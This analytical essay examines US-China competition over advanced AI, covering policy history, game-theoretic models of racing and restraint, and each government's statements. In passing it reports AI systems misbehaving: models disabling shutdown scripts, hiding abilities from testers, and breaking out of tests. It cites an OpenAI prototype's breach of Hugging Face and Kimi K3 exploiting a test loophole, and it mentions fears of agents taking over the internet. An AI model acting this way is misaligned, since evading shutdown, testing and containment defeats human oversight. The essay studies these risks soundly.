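American worry about losing to China is older than official concern about AGI. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American technology and defense circles noticed at once, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022.

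Transformer attributes this strategy partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The timing suggests this was not the main reason at first. The controls came a month before ChatGPT's release, and senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after that release. The Commerce Department justified the controls by saying China could use the chips for weapons, faster military decisions and human rights abuses. A government with no opinion about AGI could have adopted them for those reasons. But some of the people whose earlier work helped make the controls possible had thought about AGI for years. Jason Matheny, for example, had researched existential risk at Oxford.

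After ChatGPT's release, the belief spread among American policymakers that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would have a decisive and lasting advantage. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected something that fit the term AGI within a couple of years, probably during Trump's second term. He had left the White House by then, so he had less reason to say it for effect, though he still had a record to defend.

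In Abraham and colleagues' model, a decisive advantage widens the gap between first and second place, which raises G, the gain from racing alone. It does not lower c, the expected loss from catastrophe. Biden's officials also took that loss seriously. In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. The dangers it listed included biological weapons, cyberattacks and "the evasion of human control or oversight".

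Officials who expect AGI soon, fear it and think it will determine the balance of power have strong reasons both to race and to hold back. Chip controls partly free them from this choice, because a government can widen its lead by slowing its rival without cutting its own precautions. The Biden administration's controls are therefore good evidence that its officials valued the lead, but weak evidence of how they weighed it against the danger.

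### The AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. In July 2025 his administration published its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by saying that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance". In a passage quoted by Asia Times, the plan says that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits".

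This prize differs from the one Biden's officials had in mind. A country builds an ecosystem gradually, by winning customers and getting others to adopt its standards. Transformer reports that several of Trump's officials doubted AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and on this view selling chips abroad can be a way to win.

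Officials who think this way resemble the government in the repeated game that fears a catastrophe but races anyway, because it expects years of extra returns before AGI arrives. Their case for racing therefore depends largely on when they expect AGI, and Krishnan gave his view of the timing before Hassabis shortened his own forecast to two to three years. If AGI is that close, the returns from a long contest for markets no longer justify racing.

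The plan calls for research on controlling AI systems and for screening orders of synthetic DNA, but it treats regulation mainly as an obstacle. Vice President JD Vance had warned in February 2025 that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", Fox News reported. Trump later objected to separate rules in each of the 50 states. Without a single federal standard, he wrote, "China will easily catch us in the AI race", according to Asianet Newsable.

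### The directives of June 2026

By the spring of 2026, AI models had become good enough at hacking to cause a dispute within the Trump administration. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate between officials who feared faster cyberattacks and others who worried about burdening the industry. Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand, saying he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (Associated Press, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks, who was no longer AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

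Trump signed a narrower order on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Trump also told agencies to strengthen their networks, coordinate the search for software flaws with industry, and prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Officials cannot use the order to justify mandatory licenses or permits for new models.

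These measures address only one kind of misuse, hacking. A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that was good at deceiving its developers, would not qualify for early access unless it was also good at hacking. The 30 days also come late in a model's development. Even if OpenAI had cooperated fully with the order, its unreleased prototype could still have taken part in July's Hugging Face breach before government testers saw it.

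In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the best AI models "without delay" and promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". The memorandum partly addresses loss of control. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it, and must make research into controllability one of their priorities. But these duties apply to systems the government uses, and an AI could escape from a company's laboratory before any agency had adopted it.

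The memorandum's concern with control is partly about what people might do to AI systems. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or alter a system that soldiers depend on. Arcesati points out that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, and the same is true of American policy.

Trump also claimed in the memorandum that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". An official who believes this has little reason to expect restraint from China. The intelligence agencies could find out whether the claim is true, and Trump told them to prioritize studying foreign AI, including foreign AI policies "that pose a threat" to the United States. But analysts could follow that instruction without looking for signs that China was holding back.

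In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the two directives. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) observed that the administration had not abandoned its preference for innovation and light regulation. Both descriptions are accurate, because the administration became more careful about cyberattacks but did not ask anyone to develop AI more slowly.

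### Trump on winning

After the Hugging Face breach, Trump briefly seemed open to stricter rules. In July he told a reporter, "We're looking at controls" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). But he added that China had "virtually no controls" and that he did not want restrictions that would leave America second.

By mid-September, Trump was dismissing the danger. On September 13 he told reporters that people were "bringing up things that won't happen", the Associated Press reported. The next day he wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China, and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI* (Ayobami, 2026). He has repeatedly claimed that stricter regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to *A global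 AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026). On September 22, two days before he met Xi, he rejected "globalist" control of the technology, according to *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026).

If Trump means what he says, he has more than one reason to race. If catastrophes "won't happen", c is close to zero and he should race whatever China does. If China has virtually no controls, he should expect it to race, and in Abraham and colleagues' model he should then race too, however large c is. To change his choice, he would therefore have to both start fearing a catastrophe and believe that China would hold back.

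His claim about China is wrong as it stands. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Communist Party began seriously regulating AI in 2021, starting with rules on recommendation algorithms, followed by restrictions on deepfakes and, in 2023, a regulation on generative AI. The 2023 regulation was mainly meant to keep forbidden content from the public, so it is not evidence that China guards against catastrophe. But it does count against the idea that a country must choose between regulating AI and competing in it. Carnegie adds that regulation was not what allowed China to catch up.

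Trump's claims about the American lead are also hard to reconcile. He says the United States leads "by a lot" and that new rules could make it lose first place. A country far ahead can delay somewhat without losing its lead, as the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model can. His fear makes more sense if the lead is only a few months, as experts estimated in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026).

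Trump has also suggested that winning the race would help with the risks. Transformer reported that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, made a similar argument, writing that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. This is the belief that one's own AI is safer, and it can keep a government racing even after inspectors have shown that its rival is holding back.

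It is hard to know how much of this Trump believes. Between July and September he went from considering controls to calling the danger a "hoax", though no public event in those weeks gave an obvious reason to think the danger had shrunk. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic in alarm, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had backed a slowdown. Trump used the word "hoax" on September 14, in a phone call that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took on stage. Technology stocks were falling at the time. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% that day over fears that spending on AI would slow, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). A president who wants a strong stock market before an election has a reason to call the danger a hoax even if he believes it is real.

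His worry about the lead looks more sincere. He gave it as his reason for postponing the order in May and repeated it in July, when he was willing to consider controls.

### Congress and the public

In September, leaders of both parties in Congress wanted some safeguards on AI but disagreed about how fast it should be developed. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, feared losing America's edge and told people not to panic. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, wanted to "slow down" the pace of development, the Associated Press reported. Neither said what Congress should do.

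By early December, members of Congress had put forward three more definite proposals, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Proposals in Congress differ in which danger they are best suited to stop. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is most useful against misuse, since most people cannot misuse a model before it is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is better suited to loss of control. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally do to others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative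 Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on the new regulator's judgment.

The SAFE AI Act's supporters also have to assume there is still time. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, only about three months before the earliest date in Hassabis's October forecast.

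An American law would slow American developers whatever China did. Its supporters need to believe that it would slow them only a little, that the American lead is long enough to absorb a delay, or that the danger justifies holding back alone. Sacks wrote in September that if company leaders did not want superintelligence, they could simply "agree not to build it". That would spare the government from acting, but the companies would have the same problem trusting each other that the two governments have.

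American adults seem more willing than Trump to accept slower AI development. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Schmidt, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The question covered ordinary harms such as leaked data, so the result does not show that 80% fear a catastrophe.

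Opposition to data centers gives foreign observers even weaker evidence of such fear, because the usual complaints are about farmland, water and electricity bills rather than AI itself. Local opposition can slow the race, however. Developers canceled 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to research cited in *Trump Lashes Out at Data Centre Opponents* (Childs, 2026). Trump said that China "could not be happier" with the movement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don't build data centers will be 'backwards'*.

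Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) said this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

### Did companies sell the race to Washington?

A rival explanation is that American officials talk about a race because companies that profit from it taught them to. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer.

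The best evidence for this is that companies have used the same argument, that America will fall behind China, to support very different policies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that this would happen if they restricted innovations such as facial recognition. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the Action Plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules. Transformer also cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

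These companies also have access to policymakers. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was a managing director at Scale AI, a military contractor. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and others each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Fortune (2025) traced the agenda behind the Action Plan to the podcasts of Silicon Valley billionaires.

Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, focuses on global catastrophic risks and has close links to Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it also funded research groups that shaped Biden's policy. The article is more credible because it discloses these ties and criticizes that network as well as Trump's donors.

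A lobbying explanation fits the June order well, since Trump postponed the order after calls from technology leaders and the early access period shrank from 90 days to 30. Lobbying does not easily explain Biden's chip controls, which reduced American chipmakers' sales. Trump also attacked the slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk supported, so he was not simply doing what AI developers wanted. Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had more to lose from a slowdown. Because these companies want different things, a lobbying explanation has to specify which companies persuaded which officials.

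A person can also hold a view and have a financial interest in promoting it. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on winning the race, then started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. These investments are a sign that he believes his forecast, but he also stands to gain if other people believe it.

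The source of a sincere belief matters little to the game between the two governments. An official who believes a lobbyist's story about China will race for the same reason as one who reached that view alone, and better information could change either one's mind. It would not sway an official who races to please donors.

One way to tell what people believe from what they only say is to see whether they act on it when doing so is against their interests. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue, an odd decision for someone who thinks whoever wins AI wins everything. David Sacks argues, in a way that sounds sincere, that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China to build its own. But this argument suits a long contest for markets, not a race with a finish line. Anthropic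 gives up revenue by restricting access to its models in China, which is better evidence of belief, though the chip controls it supports also hold back its Chinese competitors.

Private records would also help. The lobbying explanation would be much weaker if companies' internal forecasts and officials' classified assessments described the same race as their speeches.

The most useful test of whether American officials sincerely oppose regulation because of China would be for China to accept limits that American inspectors could confirm. Officials who oppose regulation only because it would help China should then be willing to accept the same limits at home, while those who had used China as an excuse would probably find another objection. The test could still mislead, because officials who think Chinese AI is inherently more dangerous could sincerely want to keep racing.

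## What Chinese policymakers believe and say about the risk

Since at least 2023, Chinese officials have publicly warned that AI could escape human control, and their warnings have become more specific. They usually treat loss of control as one of many problems that regulators can manage while the technology spreads, and they rarely suggest when it might happen.

### What Li and Xi asked for

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries had to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, warned the World Economic Forum that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the result would be a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research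 Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. MIRI collected statements suggesting that China would cooperate, so the memo doesn't show how typical they are of Chinese officials.

Li Qiang, China's premier, called for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible" at the World AI Conference in July 2025, a few days after Trump published his Action Plan. He said that the balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus", SpaceDaily reported. He also worried that a handful of countries and firms would make AI an "exclusive game", and complained of a shortage of chips, according to News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation*. Li therefore wanted rules quickly, but he also wanted China to have more chips to develop AI faster.

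Xi made four points in his speech at the same conference on July 17, 2026, with innovation first and safety second. On safety, he asked governments to prevent "abuses and malicious use" (滥用恶用) and to keep AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). In the same paragraph he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, evidently meaning the United States.

The phrase "forestall loss of control" (防范失控) comes near the end. In Chinese, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. The link between speed and controls is looser in the official English translation. Xi did not suggest slowing down. He compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand li (about 500 kilometers) in a day, and wanted it to gallop "with both speed and stability".

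Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati took this as a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as how people use them. Xi had already raised loss of control in January, at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. That remark is better evidence of concern because he was speaking to colleagues rather than foreign guests, but he was discussing future technologies in general, and outsiders saw only a summary.

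### The national safety framework

China's most detailed official statements about loss of control come from TC260, a committee that writes cybersecurity standards. Since 2024, it has published a new edition of its AI safety framework every September, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework is not legally binding, but Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence over AI policy.

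In the first edition, the committee said it could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. In 2025 it added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first, and adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

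The government issued TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14, ten days before Trump and Xi met at the White House. The committee wrote that AI already showed a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. It said that whether this could outrun human control "demands attention and vigilance". It also described models that had disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hidden their abilities from testers, or broken out of a test and into real systems. The last case matches OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had called that a cyber incident. TC260 listed the behavior as a flaw in the models, though it also discussed autonomous attacks under cybersecurity.

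TC260 sorts risks by where they come from:

| Class of risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| Inherent (内生) | False answers, biased algorithms, models that deceive testers or refuse instructions, foreign export controls that cut off chips |
| From applications (应用) | Hijacked AI agents, robots that injure people, AI-assisted cyberattacks |
| Secondary (衍生) | Effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and AI escaping human control |

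The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", which helps explain why TC260 puts American chip controls in the same class of risk as models that deceive their testers. TC260 also groups AI escaping human control with damage to culture and ethics. These groupings do not imply equal severity, which TC260 grades separately. Neither the preface nor Xi gave a date for a loss of control.

The committee called innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and wanted regulators to "run alongside" (随行伴跑) the technology, improving the rules as they go. This approach is sensible if AI improves gradually, but regulators could not keep up if AI made the sudden leap that the same committee described in 2025.

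China has started to turn some of these principles into more specific requirements. Under guidelines issued in May 2026, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Users should also keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times reported that China had not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, though developers may hire outsiders to assess safety.

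### Is Beijing pursuing AGI?

In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan defended his view that China's leaders are not pursuing AGI. He pointed to national programs such as AI Plus, which Xi promoted in Shanghai and which is meant to spread AI through the economy and public services (Chan 2026). The Wire China made a similar case in September 2025, calling the story of a shared race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading".

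Chan's argument rests partly on a comparison of spending. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A government that thought AGI would settle the balance of power would presumably try to close that gap. But Chan attributes the gap partly to American chip controls and scarce capital, so it does not show how much China would spend without those limits. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese developers still wanted more advanced chips, although they had reorganized their work around the shortage.

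Some of the confusion comes from translation, because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". Chan examined a Beijing city government policy to promote 通用人工智能 on his blog, High Capacity. The policy offered the usual support for computing, data and models, and used the terms for AI and AGI almost interchangeably. An American who reads "AGI" in a translation may think officials are planning to transform society when they only meant better software.

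At a private meeting in Tokyo in December 2025, an AI expert from a leading Chinese university gave a similar account, saying that there was some interest in AGI but that it did not drive Party policy (Kulacki, 2025, *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*). Kulacki does not name the expert, and an academic may not know what the leadership is planning.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues instead that officials see industrial use and AGI as reinforcing each other, and that the AI Plus plan of August 2025, with its milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035, serves both. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* supports this with a study of one city, where researchers hope that exposing AI to real-world problems will lead to general AI.

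These studies make China's use of AI in factories weaker evidence that it does not want AGI. But they also make the claim that China is racing hard to disprove. If every hospital or factory that adopts AI counts as a step towards AGI, almost nothing China could do with AI would be evidence that it was not racing.

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes a middle position. It considers four interpretations of China's behavior and concludes that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. In its account, AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. This seems the best reading of the public evidence. Chan is persuasive about the purpose of the official programs, but most of them predate the advances of 2026,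 and priorities can change faster than five-year plans.

### Company leaders who want AGI

The strongest evidence of a Chinese race to AGI comes from companies. In July 2026 the Chinese press published comments that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had made at a meeting with investors. The comments came from a leaked transcript, according to Feng (2026) in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. Liang said that the company's long-term goal was AGI and that it was not trying to maximize profit, according to Now Finance's *DeepSeek丨梁文鋒:公司長期目標是做AGI 不追求利潤最大化*. DeepSeek would put little effort into video generation and other projects it considered distractions. Liang probably meant what he said, because few investors want to hear that profit comes second.

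Other company leaders have been open about their aims. Eddie Wu, head of Alibaba, has called AGI a certainty and said that superintelligence is the company's ultimate goal. Tang Jie, founder of the AI company Zhipu, spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held in Beijing in January 2026. Leading researchers from Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Tencent also spoke there, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

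People who doubt that Beijing is racing do not dispute any of this. Chan told Congress that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, but said they were unusual in an industry more concerned with efficiency, adoption and robots. The two sides disagree about how far the companies speak for the state. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Liang met Li Qiang and Xi. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, written as a debate, the believer in a race sees these meetings as serious recognition from the state. The skeptic replies that the Party wanted to show its crackdown on technology companies was over, which does not mean it will pay for AGI. The skeptic has the better argument, since the meetings would have been politically useful whatever Xi thought of AGI.

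Even Liang expects AGI to come in stages. In Liang's view, AI first has to learn continually from experience, as people do. It could then take over more human work and help develop better AI, which Liang called a gradual breakthrough, and it would master robots only later. TC260 worried that this same process, in which AI speeds up AI research, might exceed human control.

### Why expecting gradual change weakens the case for restraint

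Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An official who believes this can support safety rules but see little reason to slow down, because they expect regulators to have time to correct their mistakes. In the model, such an official has a low c, the expected loss from catastrophe. An official who fears a catastrophe but thinks AGI is far off may race anyway, as in the repeated game.

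Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, has cited the danger as a reason to move faster. Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American developers were debating. He accepted the need for balance but said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks". Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, called acceleration the wrong answer for both countries. Chinese developers already have some of the experience Xu suggested they lacked. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, exploited a loophole to get around the limits of a test environment. Learning from experience also works better for misuse than for loss of control, from which a country might not recover.

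Expecting gradual change can also make restraint easier, because it reduces the advantage of coming first. In the earlier example, first place was worth 100 and second place 20, which made G, the gain from racing alone, 16. Suppose Chinese officials think that a country can adopt AGI soon after its rival and get most of the benefit, so that second place is worth 80. G then falls to 0.2 × 20 = 4. A government with a c of 10 would race in the original example, but here it would hold back if it were more than 40% sure that its rival would too.

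Whether gradualism favors racing or restraint therefore depends on whether it reduces c or G more, and on what a government would have to stop doing. If Chan is right, Chinese leaders would give up little by agreeing not to build superintelligence but a great deal by agreeing to slow AI in factories and hospitals. If American officials tested China's willingness to hold back by proposing a general slowdown, China might refuse, and the officials might wrongly conclude that it wanted to win a race to AGI.

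### How industrial policy can look like a sprint

Chan described China's effort to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like". China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Chinese chipmakers aim to increase their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) to 100,000 within one or two years. The government also has a $138 billion venture capital fund, with robots and other physical uses of AI as a key target. An American official who expects AGI by 2028 could easily conclude that China is preparing for the last stage of a race to AGI.

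Fear of losing its supply of chips would have given China reason to take the same measures, whatever its leaders thought about AGI. According to Chan, China had tried to build a chip industry for decades, but American controls under Trump and Biden pushed the effort "into high gear".

How strongly China's chip expansion suggests a sprint to AGI depends on how likely China would be to expand anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China is sprinting, and then learns that it is rapidly expanding chip production. The analyst believes China would be 95% likely to do this if it were sprinting, and 85% likely if it only wanted secure supplies and better factories. The news should then raise the analyst's estimate from 30% to just 32%. But if the analyst thinks a China with ordinary industrial aims would be only 20% likely to expand so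 fast, the estimate should rise to 67%.

The United States may then tighten its chip controls, which would give China another reason to make its own chips and give American analysts more evidence that China is racing.

Chinese officials can misread American plans in the same way. CNAS concluded that AGI was not China's central aim, but still recommended that the United States rehearse when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China got there first. Planning for an unlikely event is reasonable, but a Chinese official could take these recommendations as a sign that Washington had decided to race. On September 13, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that models such as Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. An official with that fear may support safety rules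 at home and still want stronger Chinese models for defense.

### What public statements cannot settle

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offered two explanations for Xi's emphasis on safety. Officials treated the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant when Chinese models were far behind, but they may have more to fear now that the models are close to the frontier. They also have more to gain by persuading foreign customers and governments that China is responsible. Lu could not say whether the change was strategic or opportunistic, and the speeches would be much the same under either explanation.

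TC260 published the third edition of the safety framework in English as well as Chinese, and Thorbecke thought it was clearly aimed at Western audiences. It must also be meant for Chinese readers, because the Chinese text contains the warnings too, along with detailed instructions for Chinese developers. The state has put forward scientists who worry about the risk, which is further evidence that the concern is not just for foreigners. Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng help lead China's AI safety institute, founded in 2025. Yao has warned of "existential risks", and Zeng has said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Chinese leaders may not share these scientists' estimates of the risk, but they are evidently willing to give them a platform.

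Choices that involve a sacrifice are better evidence of what policymakers believe, and the clearest so far concerns open models, which anyone can download and modify. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing official concern that people will abuse these models. TC260 notes that users can remove their safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. Yet in Shanghai, Xi encouraged open-source AI, and Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China explained in DigiChina's forum that open models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Chinese leaders apparently value that influence more than they fear misuse of open models, for now.

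If Chinese policymakers restrict open models, their reason may be unclear. Arcesati noted that possible limits on foreign access could reflect fear of unsafe AI or a wish to keep Chinese know-how at home. Observers can also miss evidence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many in the West underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

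Outsiders do not know how likely Xi or his advisers think a catastrophe is, or when they expect AGI. Most national plans do not mention AGI, which is some evidence that it is not the main goal, but a government that wanted to reach AGI first might have kept that aim secret. Chinese leaders could have approved the speeches and frameworks published so far whether they expected AGI in 2028 or in 2040.

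## How each government misjudges the other's fear

Neither government can observe how frightened the other is, so each has to infer it from speeches and actions. A wrong inference alone can cause a race, because in the earlier example even a frightened government holds back only if it is more than 53% sure that its rival will hold back too.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative. People believe a driver's turn signal, for example, because the driver has nothing to gain by misleading them.

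In the earlier payoffs, frightened and bold governments alike do better if the rival holds back, whatever they intend to do themselves. Both therefore have a reason to warn of catastrophe and promise to be careful. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990, about games like the stag hunt, that if someone planning to break a promise to cooperate would still make it, the promise is no evidence of what the speaker will do.

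Racing is only weak evidence that a government is not afraid, because a frightened government that distrusts its rival also races. Even so, a government's actions can seem more reliable than its words. Chinese leaders warn about loss of control while their country expands chip production, and American leaders discuss guardrails while approving data centers.

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained how officials misjudge a rival's fear in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). They fit new information to what they already believe about the rival. They know their own measures are defensive, assume the rival knows it too, and conclude that a rival who arms in response must be aggressive. They also think foreign countries are more united than they are, and mistake the separate acts of companies, ministries and newspapers for a plan. Jervis called the result a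 spiral, but he did not think every conflict was one, because some states really are aggressive and take concessions as weakness.

Andrew Kydd modeled the problem as a game in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Each side is unsure whether the other would return cooperation or exploit it, and trust is the belief that the other side would return it. A government can earn trust with a costly signal, an act that would be too damaging for a government only pretending to be trustworthy.

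The earlier payoffs show how large a sacrifice must be to convince a rival that a government is frightened. Suppose the rival responds to the sacrifice by holding back. A government with a c of 30 would then hold back too, and its payoff would rise from 30 in a mutual race to 60 under mutual restraint. A government with a c of 10 would keep racing, and its payoff would rise from 50 to 66. Only the frightened government would therefore make a sacrifice of between 16 and 30. But if it thought there was only a 60% chance of a response, it would give up no more than 18. If it gave up 12, the rival could not be sure it was frightened, because a bold government that was certain of a response would give up 12 too.

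Kydd's main example of successful reassurance is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev signed a 1987 treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. He also withdrew from Afghanistan, announced a cut of half a million troops and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. These steps were reassuring because a Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe would have been unlikely to take them.

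A speech should change a careful listener's mind much less than an act that leaders who only wanted to protect their lead would rarely attempt. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 30% chance that American leaders are frightened enough to hold back. If frightened leaders would give a grave speech 90% of the time, and leaders who only wanted to protect their lead would give it 70% of the time, the speech should raise the official's estimate to 36%. If frightened leaders were just as likely to attempt the act, but only 10% of the others would, seeing it should raise the estimate from 30% to 79%.

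### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

On September 12, 2026, twelve days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Anthropic's head, Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face breach. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet.

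He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei also wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centers abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He thought such measures could "widen America's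 lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a line that People's Daily quoted against him in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He wrote in the same essay that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China.

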